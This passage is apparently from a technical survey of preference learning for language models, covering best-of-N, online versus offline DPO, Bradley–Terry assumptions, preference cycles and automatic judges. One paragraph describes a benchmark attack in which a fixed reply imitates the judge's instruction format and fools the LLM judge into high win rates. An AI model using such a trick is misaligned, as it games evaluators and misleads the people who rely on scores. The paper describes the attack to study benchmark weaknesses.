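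Exploring one step at a time can reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a correct solution has ten steps, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time if the earlier ones are correct. Sampling whole solutions succeeds on average once in 10 billion attempts, whereas a learner that could check each step would need about ten attempts per step. Foster and colleagues prove a gain of this kind if the optimal policy has a suitable token-by-token form. Their bound then depends on the coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses.

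### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N responses, without training the policy. Gao and colleagues found that the true quality of the chosen response eventually falls as N increases. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this happens and whether a better selection rule could prevent it.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are good, 0.1% are bad but get the highest scores from the reward model, and the rest are bad and get low scores. The chosen response is good if the sample contains a good response and none of the overrated ones.

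| Number of samples, N | Chance that the chosen response is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 80% |
| 64 | 94% |
| 256 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 4,000 | 2% |

The reward model here is right about 99.9% of the responses, but a large enough sample nearly always includes one that it gets wrong.

Coverage also limits every other way of using the same reward model. Let e² be the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses. For any selection algorithm, there are problems in which its shortfall against some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C is at least

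```
¼ × √( C × e² )
```

With a typical error e of 0.05 and a C of 100, the shortfall is at least 0.125, no matter how many samples the algorithm draws. The limit exists because e can be small even when the scores for rare responses are far off. For example, a kind of response that makes up 1% of the reference's output could have scores that are wrong by 0.5 without raising e above 0.05.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get as close to the best policy as any algorithm can, but only with a well-chosen N and a strict form of coverage that limits the largest probability ratio, not just the average. The largest ratio can be far above the average. If a policy matches the reference except for moving 1% of its probability to a response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, the average ratio is about 101 and the largest is 10,000.

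InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, uses the chi-squared penalty from χPO to decide which samples to keep. The penalty stops it from selecting for ever higher learned scores, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. On the GSM8K school mathematics questions, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy didn't fall. This is a fairly direct test of the theory, because both methods used the same samples and reward model and the answers could be checked. A developer who can measure true accuracy could avoid much of the decline by choosing a smaller N, so InferenceTimePessimism is most useful to developers who can't measure it.

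### Testing explanations of the online–offline gap

Several studies have found that online training produces better models than offline training, but they disagree about why. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an influential early comparison, tested and rejected several explanations and concluded that training on the policy's own samples is essential.

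Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, find this conclusion puzzling. Standard RLHF labels the new samples with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons that DPO uses, so the samples add no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove that if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, then RLHF and direct training on the pairs give the same policy. Any real difference between the two methods must therefore come from something the proof leaves out.

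Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online DPO using Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task. The offline version learned from human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the top and bottom ones. The reward model started from the same instruction-tuned model and learned from the same human comparisons. Both versions had the same settings and number of training steps, and the researchers tuned offline DPO until it did better than in earlier papers.

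Starting from the instruction-tuned model, online training beat offline training by about 10 to 12 points, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap was about the same when both used only a fraction of the human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. Swamy and colleagues then changed the experiment to test possible causes.

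| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training exploits GPT-4o's preferences | Measure the training objective instead of win rate | The online round still improved the DPO policy |
| More samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the online data by adding prompts | Almost no change in win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs written by the instruction-tuned model | An online round still improved the DPO policy |
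| Reward models do better only on unfamiliar responses | Compare accuracy on held-out pairs of the usual kind | The reward model was more accurate there too |

They also doubt that weak regularisation explains the gap, since both versions used the same KL penalty and SimPO does well without a reference policy. This conflicts with Song and colleagues' emphasis on the penalty, although the two papers share three authors. HyPO's results suggest a middle position, that an online penalty closes part of the gap.

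In the test with pairs from the instruction-tuned model, offline DPO did about as well as online training from the same starting point. This matters for Tang and colleagues' explanation because it suggests that the original gap may have come partly from the human comparisons, which involved summaries by many different models. The labels also changed, from human choices to GPT-4o's, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the summaries. But the result fits the view that pairs are more useful when the model being trained wrote them.

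The evidence is clearer that a reward model learns more from a given set of pairs than a policy does. Swamy and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the same comparisons: an ordinary reward model, which gives a finished summary a single score; a policy that scores a summary by its log-probability; and a DPO policy, whose score also involves the reference policy. The reward model predicted held-out choices best and the DPO policy worst, and the ranking was the same when the models picked the best of many new summaries. A reward model can therefore correct a policy that learned from the same data, but only by scoring responses that aren't in the data. Fresh samples can thus help even though they contain no new information about human preferences.

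### Whether judging is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues attribute the reward model's advantage to the fact that judging a finished response is often simpler than writing one. They call this a generation–verification gap and use a maze as an example. Anyone can judge a path by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one they have to know which way to turn at every junction.

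A policy trained with DPO faces the harder problem because it has to assign a probability to each token. The correct probability of the first token depends on the rewards of all the responses that could begin with it:

```
value of a token  =  log of the sum of exp( reward )  over every response that continues from it
```

For a 100-token response, the first token's value is a sum over 128,000⁹⁹ continuations. A reward model doesn't have to learn these sums, because it only scores complete responses. According to Swamy and colleagues, learning a simple reward and then running reinforcement learning on it restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. The argument also assumes that neural networks need less data to learn simpler functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones.

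One test of the idea varied the size of the reward model that picked the best of N summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large network.

They also removed the gap in difficulty between writing and judging in two ways, to see whether the advantage of online training would disappear. In one task, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which should be about as easy to write as to judge. Online training improved the DPO policy by about one percentage point at most. But short responses also make it much easier for samples and training pairs to cover the good answers. An explanation based on coverage would predict the same result, so this test doesn't favour either explanation.

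The other task kept the summaries at normal length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary the model's summary reproduces in the same order. Scoring a summary this way requires the reference summary, and anyone who has it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement here, even though a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, which shows that the policy hadn't reached its limit. This task provides better evidence for the explanation because the number of possible responses stayed the same. However, a reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary for a new post, so its scores may have been poor. The result could then mean only that online training needs an accurate reward model, whatever makes it accurate.

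Other researchers attribute the gap to policies with too few parameters, as Gopalan and colleagues do in their misspecification argument. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a policy that DPO leaves unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues note that the example depends on an unusually symmetric reward.

A variant of their three-response problem has the same property. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, and θ starts at zero. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and all pairs are equally common, response 1's wins over response 3 raise θ exactly as much as response 2's wins lower it, so DPO stays at an average reward of 0.67. At β = 0.1, RLHF's optimum has an average reward of almost 1, because it gives either response 1 or response 2 nearly all the time. A separate reward model can represent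 that both responses are good, although this policy can't favour both at once.

This explanation differs from Swamy and colleagues' in what should happen to the gap as data accumulate. The gap should eventually close if offline DPO only needs more examples than a reward model does, but it should remain if the policy can't represent the right reward. Swamy and colleagues measured a constant gap, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because they could only reduce the number of human comparisons from the full dataset, not increase it.

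The size of the gap also varies widely between studies. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO led offline DPO by only 0.7 points on average across 11 benchmarks, much less than the 10 to 12 points on Reddit summaries. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model also favoured online training, which worked best with a separate reward model. But their judge kept supplying new labels during online training, so the argument that fresh samples add no information doesn't apply. Swamy and colleagues predict a wider gap on longer tasks, such as conversations with many turns. But longer responses are also harder to cover, so a wider gap wouldn't show which explanation is right. A more decisive experiment would keep response length fixed, make the reward gradually more complicated, and measure the reward model's accuracy at each step.

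## Whether human choices fit the assumed models

All the competing explanations of the online–offline gap, and most of the theorems, treat human comparisons as noisy readings of a single score per response. Real choices could depart from this model in four ways. The score may not be a weighted sum of the features that a theorem takes as known. It may depend on context, such as who is asking, for what purpose, or which other responses are available. Different groups of people may score the same response differently. And preferences may be circular, so no set of scores fits them.

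These departures from the assumed models invalidate different theorems and need different remedies. A nonlinear reward invalidates the regret bounds for linear bandits but is compatible with the Bradley–Terry model. Disagreement between groups can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if no preferences are cyclic. A general preference model can represent cycles, but it does not help a user whose needs differ from the majority's.

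### Linear in which features

The theorems assume that the reward is linear in features given to the learner before any comparisons. Nearly every reward model is linear in a weaker sense, because reward models usually end in a linear layer. Lee and colleagues keep the stronger assumption in their theory of cyclic preferences.

When developers train the whole network, the features change along with the weights. The model can then learn a non-linear reward even if its last layer is linear. This may be why a larger non-linear head did not by itself improve the other algorithms in Asghari and colleagues' experiment.

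The assumption is stronger when the features are fixed. Zhao and Jun learned only linear weights on the frozen features of a 2-billion-parameter model, and more human labels still improved predictions of held-out choices. This suggests that a linear score captures part of people's preferences, but the experiment doesn't show how much a nonlinear score on the same features would add. Comparing the two on human labels would test the assumption directly.

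### A majority favourite that comes second

When groups of raters disagree, a single score for each response can be misleading even with unlimited data. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every rater is consistent, and the majority preferences contain no cycle because a majority prefers A to each of the others. The table compares the raters' preferences with the best Bradley–Terry fit when raters compare all three pairs equally often.

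| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though most raters prefer A to B. If the developer drops C from the data, A scores 0.41 points above B, although the raters' preferences between A and B are the same as before.

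RLHF enlarges the small lead that B has in the full data. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives B more than 95% of the time.

More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate if the pairs are sampled uniformly and the reward model can represent any scores. Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda count. If the pairs are not sampled uniformly, the ranking can change. In the example, A comes first if comparisons of A with B are more than twice as common as each of the other two kinds.

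This result can also occur without the Bradley–Terry model. IPO also maximises an average win rate, so if each of the three responses is equally likely to be the opponent, it gives B 65% of the time and A 33% at β = 0.1. A Nash policy without a penalty always gives A, because no response beats A more than half the time.

The fit can put B first even when a much larger majority prefers A, if the data contain many weak alternatives. Suppose 90% of raters rank A first, B second and nine near-copies of C last, while 10% rank B first, the copies of C next and A last. A wins 90% of its comparisons and B wins 91%, so the fit puts B first. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so a dataset could easily contain such copies.

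Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) ran the 60–40 example on a real model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They asked Gemma 2 2B for its favourite colour, with blue, red and green standing for A, B and C. They drew 2,048 labelled pairs from an artificial population, then trained one copy of the model with RLHF and another with SPO, a self-play algorithm that approximates a Nash policy. After training, the RLHF copy answered red nearly all the time, and the SPO copy answered blue. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue, while SPO still gave blue.

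The researchers also tried a population whose majority preferences form a cycle. SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always gave the same one. In theory, equal scores would have left the reference policy unchanged, but learned scores are never exactly equal. At β = 0.01, a chance gap of 0.1 between two scores multiplies the odds of one response over the other by about 22,000. These runs show that the theorems describe actual training, but because the researchers chose the population, the runs aren't evidence of how often real raters divide in this way.

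A is also not obviously the better answer. Suppose the 60% value A at 10 and B at 9, while the 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. B's average value is 9.4 and A's is 6. But if the 60% value B at only 1 and the 40% value it at only 2, B's average falls to 1.4 while A's stays at 6. Both cases produce the same labels, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, because of this, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

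The Borda count also rewards dishonest labels. If the raters who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first, with an average win rate of 60%, compared with 50% for C and 40% for B.

### Context that the reward model never sees

In the 60–40 example, the rater's group affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any such influence hidden context. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or the rater's mood, but not information in the prompt, because the reward model receives the prompt.

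They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on all users' choices learns to give a low score to information about the grant, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts the few who need the money. A Nash policy has the same fault, because most users prefer responses that leave the grant out. Giving the reward model the missing information about the user fixes this problem.

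Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. In about half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the rest, the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which criterion the rater used. The researchers gave several reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one, and measured how accurately it predicted held-out human choices about helpfulness.

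| Human labels used | Type of score | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution, ranked by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution, ranked by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because some labels favour it and others don't, so ranking by the 1st percentile of that range penalises it. This roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary reward model and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points.

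The width of the ranges can also be used to test for hidden context. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the prompt and response explain. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together, so mixing the purposes left much more of the variation unexplained. In a second version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Combining the labels lowered r² in both versions, but the values differed so much between versions that r² can't be read as the percentage of labels affected by hidden context.

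This is good evidence from human labels that purpose changes which response people choose. But the test was easy, because the dataset's designers gave raters two different questions. It doesn't show how much hidden context remains when all raters follow the same instructions.

### When more alternatives are on offer

The word "context" can also refer to the other responses a rater sees. In choice theory, the principle that extra options shouldn't affect a comparison is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The term has two meanings in this literature. A voting rule satisfies IIA if the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two. The Bradley–Terry fit violated this when removing C changed the winner. A model of individual choices satisfies IIA if the ratio between the chances of choosing A and choosing B stays the same whatever other options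 are available.

The second meaning causes problems when responses are near-copies. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, "dog" should win half the time whether or not "feline" is on the list. But the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options gives each word a one-third chance, so adding a synonym for "cat" lowers the predicted share of people who prefer dogs.

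They then showed that this assumption can reverse what a reward model learns. All the data concerned one question, whether Robert Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 supplied more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who preferred an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs matched about 70% of the choices in a test set. When each training comparison instead had one short answer and three informative ones, the match rate fell below 50%.

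The arithmetic explains the reversal. With four options, the simulated raters still chose the short answer 30% of the time, but an average option should win only 25%. The model therefore infers that the short answer is better:

```
exp( r_short ) / ( exp( r_short ) + 3 × exp( r_informative ) )  =  0.3
exp( r_short − r_informative )  =  3 × 0.3 / 0.7  ≈  1.29
```

It predicts that the short answer would win 56% of comparisons with an informative one, but the true figure is 30%. Xu, Dong and colleagues show that DPO has the same fault with such data.

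They suggest that converting each choice into pairs might help, but the simplest conversion doesn't, at least in this case. If the favourite counts as beating each of the other three answers, a rater who chooses the short answer adds three wins over informative answers, while a rater who chooses an informative answer adds only one win over the short one. The short answer therefore again appears to win 56% of the time. Full rankings would solve the problem, because raters who prefer informative answers would place all three above the short one.

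Xu, Dong and colleagues find that, with ordinary pairs, the flaw is not pronounced for standard RLHF. It does affect some other algorithms, such as inclusive learning, which fits the language model's own probabilities to people's choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the model can express in 10 ways, and the rest prefer one that it can express in 1,000 ways. Inclusive learning makes each version of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each version of the other, so the popular idea gets only 1.5% of the total probability. Long answers have more paraphrases, so the algorithm comes to favour them. RLHF largely avoids this because it multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, which already divide each idea's probability among its paraphrases.

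All of these failures can occur even when people's preferences are consistent. Raters in the examples keep the same opinions throughout, and only the fitted model changes. Experiments with simulated raters can't show whether people reverse their preference between two responses when a third appears or when the instructions are worded differently.

### Telling disagreement from noise

A reward model treats a 60–40 split in favor of response A as noise around a shared score, but the split could arise in two ways. Each rater might choose A 60% of the time if asked repeatedly, or 60% of raters might always choose A while the others never do. Two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time in both cases, so measuring agreement between raters can't distinguish the two cases. Asking the same rater twice can, because raters repeat their answer 52% of the time in the first case and always in the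 second.

Extra labels average out noise, but they don't remove differences in preference between groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who note that the team behind Anthropic's dataset observed a high level of disagreement in its annotations, include both noise and differing preferences in their model of hidden context. A low r² therefore doesn't show which is responsible.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) work out the cost of persistent differences in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. Their learner receives labels from M sources in each of K rounds, and each source may depart from an ideal judge. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best achievable regret is

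```
√(K / M)  +  ω
```

Here ω is an upper limit on the total difference, over all rounds, between any source's preference probabilities and the ideal ones. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50. If each source is off by 5 percentage points on average, ω is 500. Hiring more raters shrinks only the first term, which is already the smaller one. The theorem also assumes that an ideal judge exists. In the Pell Grant example, both groups of students are right about what helps them, so it's unclear whose choices should count as errors.

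### What would establish a human cycle

Noise alone produces apparent cycles. Suppose A scores one point above B and B one point above C, and a rater judges each pair once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three judgments form a cycle 13% of the time. Random judgments would form one 25% of the time. The raw frequency of cycles is therefore a poor test of whether scores exist.

The direction of the cycles is more informative. Any Bradley–Terry model implies

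```
P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A)  =  P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)
```

so noise produces cycles in the two directions equally often. If A truly beats B, B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time each, the answers form a cycle in that direction 21.6% of the time and in the other direction 6.4%. The total of 28% is barely above the rate for random answers, but the imbalance is clear.

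Measuring a preference cycle takes many labels on the same responses. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 60% preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 labels on one pair, and a cycle among three responses has three pairs. A dataset in which each response appears in only one pair can't reveal a cycle. Any preference probabilities then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because each pair's score gap can equal the log-odds of its preference.

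Proponents of general preference models cite evidence from psychology. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) both refer to the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work. That work makes it plausible that people sometimes have cyclic preferences, but it predates language models, so it doesn't measure how common cycles are in people's preferences among model responses.

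Both teams constructed the cyclic data for their own tests. Huang, Li and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness. They looked for three responses where A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, then labelled each pair according to the quality on which the intended winner scored higher. No person had expressed a cyclic preference. The cycles are a form of hidden context, because a reward model given the quality behind each label could score every response separately on each quality, and the cycle would disappear.

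Majority preferences can also form a cycle, as in Zeng and colleagues' example of three raters. If each rater in a large group picked one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, a cycle would occur about 9% of the time. Most of those majorities would be tiny, though, and a Nash policy gains little when every comparison is nearly a tie.

### Cycles in language models' choices

Language models also make cyclic choices. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used Llama 3 models to judge responses from two preference datasets and reports an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, or 8.5% on instruction following alone. For comparison, a judge that had no preference between the responses and always picked the first one shown would produce cycles in a quarter of triples if the order were random.

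*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied the models' own preferences instead of their judgments of quality. Across 20 models choosing among Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). Position bias accounts for part of this trend. Models with a strong bias towards one position were more likely to have cycles. When the researchers excluded the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a second measure based on ranks was no longer statistically significant.

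Another possible cause, according to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), is that a model follows one coherent ranking in some samples and a different one in others, much as different groups of raters may disagree. Combining the samples then produces a cycle that neither ranking contains.

These measurements are not a substitute for human ones. Position bias in a model is not evidence about cycles in a person's values, and a model with very few cycles may still fail to represent a human population that has many. The measurements do affect how to interpret Nash training against a model judge, since the policy may be adapting to that judge's inconsistencies.

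### Whether general preference models predict choices better

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a general preference model that can learn cycles without processing every pair of responses. Their network learns a list of features for each response, like the arrows in the earlier cycle example, and combines two lists with a fixed bilinear formula. Scoring 16 responses therefore takes 16 passes through the network, while a model that processes two responses at once needs 120. A separate part of the network sets the weight of each dimension based on the prompt, so honesty could matter more for one request and creativity for another.

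This model was almost perfectly accurate on constructed cycles, where the Bradley–Terry model did about as well as guessing. That result mainly confirms the mathematics, since a single ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also report that their model was more accurate than the Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench, an ordinary benchmark of preferred and rejected responses.

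Huang, Li and colleagues argue that the general model is poor at representing a response that beats everything in a cycle. With two dimensions it is impossible. Each arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle to one side of it, while the arrows in a cycle must extend all the way round. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

```
preference score for y1 over y2  =  r(y1) − r(y2)  +  cyclic part(y1, y2)
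```

A response with a high enough r can then beat all the others, regardless of how the others compare with each other. On constructed data with one dominant response and a three-way cycle, the hybrid identified the dominant response sooner than the general model and ended with higher accuracy.

They retrained all three kinds of model on the same roughly 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2. The next table gives each model's average accuracy over the benchmark's six subject areas.

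| Preference model | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General, 2 dimensions | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General, 4 dimensions | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid, 2 dimensions plus a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid, 4 dimensions plus a score | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The general model has no consistent advantage over Bradley–Terry here. The hybrid does better at both sizes, but only by 0.9 to 1.7 points at its best setting, and each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the limited number of test prompts alone. Huang, Li and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead in the Ties category, where several answers are equally correct. At 8B, it leads by 74.51% to 73.53%. These percentages match a set of 102 prompts, so the difference is one prompt.

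The benchmark is also poorly suited to detecting the benefits of cyclic preferences. Its tasks mostly involve picking a correct or better answer out of four, which a single score can represent. If the hybrid's small gain is real, it could come from a more flexible network. Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part probably learned some of the ordinary ranking too, because its features didn't average to zero as the theory requires.

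Their results offer only weak support for weighting the dimensions by prompt. Replacing the prompt-dependent weights with fixed ones lowered the hybrid's average by 1.1 or 0.4 points at 2B, depending on the number of dimensions. At 8B, it lowered one average by 0.4 points and raised the other by 0.4. These tests vary only whether the weights depend on the prompt, so they don't measure how much a reward model would gain from information about the user.

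### Language models trained by Nash methods

A more accurate preference model helps a developer only if it leads to a better policy. Huang, Li and colleagues used each of their preference models to train policies over three rounds of SPPO, the self-play algorithm that failed to converge in the simulation by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues. They also tried DSPPO, a version that reweights the hybrid's two parts between rounds. GPT models graded the results.

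On Arena-Hard, with preference models built on Gemma 2B, the win rates were 40.9% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO, 42.1% for the general model with SPPO and 46.8% for the hybrid with DSPPO. The hybrid with DSPPO also did best when the same preference models were used to train a larger policy, Gemma 2 9B. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO and 38.4% for the starting model. Bradley–Terry, which cannot represent cyclic preferences, therefore achieved most of the improvement over the starting model.

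The schedule in DSPPO makes it doubtful that cycles explain the rest. In round t, it uses

```
score  =  (1 + λ/√t) × ordinary part  +  (1 − λ/√t) × cyclic part
```

At the default λ of 1, the cyclic part is weighted 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The ordinary part is weighted 2, 1.71 and 1.58. The best policies therefore came from training that reduced the weight of cycles in every round and doubled the ordinary scores in the first.

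The results of varying λ support the same conclusion. With preference models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 41.9% at the default and 40.6% when both parts kept their normal weights. It fell to 38.7% at a λ of −1, which starts with only the cyclic part. Huang, Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models should learn the general ranking before the finer cyclic preferences. Alternatively, the ordinary part may be responsible for nearly all of the performance and benefit from larger weights. Training with plain Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by the same factors would distinguish between these explanations.

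All these runs use self-play, so they compare preference models but don't compare Nash training with RLHF. The benchmarks also can't test the equilibrium theorem, because they compare each policy with one fixed set of responses instead of with its strongest opponent.

### The case for a single score

A Bradley–Terry model can rank responses correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context makes each response's value vary independently around its average, with the same distribution of variation for every response, then under a mild condition the fitted scores rank the responses by average value. The variation doesn't have to follow the Gumbel distribution that produces the logistic formula. The theorem doesn't cover the 60–40 example because the disagreement there is concentrated on A, which some raters rank first and others last.

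Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of responses, so errors in the probabilities don't affect it if they leave the ranking unchanged. RLHF also uses the size of the gaps between rewards. If all the gaps are too large by the same factor, a larger β corrects the error, and developers already tune β.

Held-out accuracy can't show whether a richer model is necessary. The reward model trained only on helpfulness predicted 72.6% of human choices. If people followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and every pair had a score gap of 1, even a perfect reward model would predict only 73%. The same accuracy could result from randomness in each person's choices, stable groups that disagree, or cyclic preferences.

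Separating these explanations would require repeated human labels on the same responses. A study of 100 prompts, with three responses each and 200 labels per pair, would take 60,000 labels, about as many as the fine-tuning dataset that Ji and colleagues used. If half the labels came from asking the same raters again a few weeks later, the study could also measure how stable their choices are.

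## Model judges, real users and developers' choices

Many of the win rates in this field come from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model replaces human raters. A higher score can mean that the responses are better, or only that they suit the judge. Votes from real users help to distinguish these two cases. Developers' technical reports add another kind of evidence, because a team that has to release a working model must choose an algorithm.

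### How the benchmarks score a model

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. For each one, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the tested model. The original Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Its judge grades how much better one answer is than the other, and it grades each pair in both orders to offset any bias towards one position. A Bradley–Terry fit then turns the grades into a win rate against a fixed baseline.

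Model judges tend to favour long answers, and preference training tends to make answers longer. AlpacaEval's developers correct for this by fitting a logistic model to the judge's choices:

```
log-odds of winning  =  quality of the model  +  effect of the length difference  +  effect of the prompt
```

The corrected win rate is what this formula predicts when both answers have the same length. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.41. If its longer answers account for 0.30 of that, the corrected win rate is about 53%.

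AlpacaEval's length correction removes only the effect of length that its formula captures. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by one of Ivison's co-authors, reports that the PPO models from their study scored highly on the length-corrected AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy".

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same text in reply to every prompt. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. The null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. A high score therefore does not guarantee a useful answer, even after the length correction, although this was a deliberate attack and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a text.

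### How closely judges agree with people

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked automatic judges against 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The table shows how often each judge agreed with users on individual choices, excluding ties, and the correlation between its ranking of 20 models and the users' ranking.

| Judge | Agreement on single comparisons | Correlation of rankings |
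|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Arena-Hard's instructions | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o with AlpacaEval's instructions | 67.1% | 0.93 |
| Athene-RM-70B, a reward model | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini with AlpacaEval's instructions | 62.8% | 0.88 |

A judge that disagrees with users on a third of comparisons can still rank models almost as they do, because errors that favour no particular model average out. Some of the disagreement also arises because users don't always agree with each other. However, the 20 models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter chat model to GPT-4o, whereas algorithm comparisons usually involve models with the same starting point and similar scores. In those comparisons, a small bias towards one style of answer could change the order.

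Such a bias exists in at least some reward models. *CHARM* (2025) used five reward models to score many language models' AlpacaEval answers. The scores generally rose with the language models' Chatbot Arena ratings, but the reward models overrated some language models, all of which had been through preference optimisation. This bias would exaggerate the benefit of preference training over the starting model. It would distort a comparison between two algorithms only if one benefited from it more. The finding may not fully apply to GPT-4-style judges, because reward models score one answer at a time. But Lambert (2026) notes that frontier models such as GPT-4 are known to favour long answers and text like their own.

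Judges are also unreliable on some questions that have a right answer. Frick and colleagues gave them one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt. With Arena-Hard's instructions, Claude 3.5 picked the correct response 86% of the time in mathematics but only 54% of the time in coding, barely better than chance. A baseline that picked the wordier response was right only 31% of the time in coding, so the wordier program in this test was usually wrong. For claims about coding, running the program gives much better evidence than a judge's verdict.

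### Nine reward models in front of real users

Frick and colleagues also tested which offline measurements predict what people will think of a trained model. They used DPO to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, changing only the reward model that labelled the data. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response picked at random from its ranking became the rejected one.

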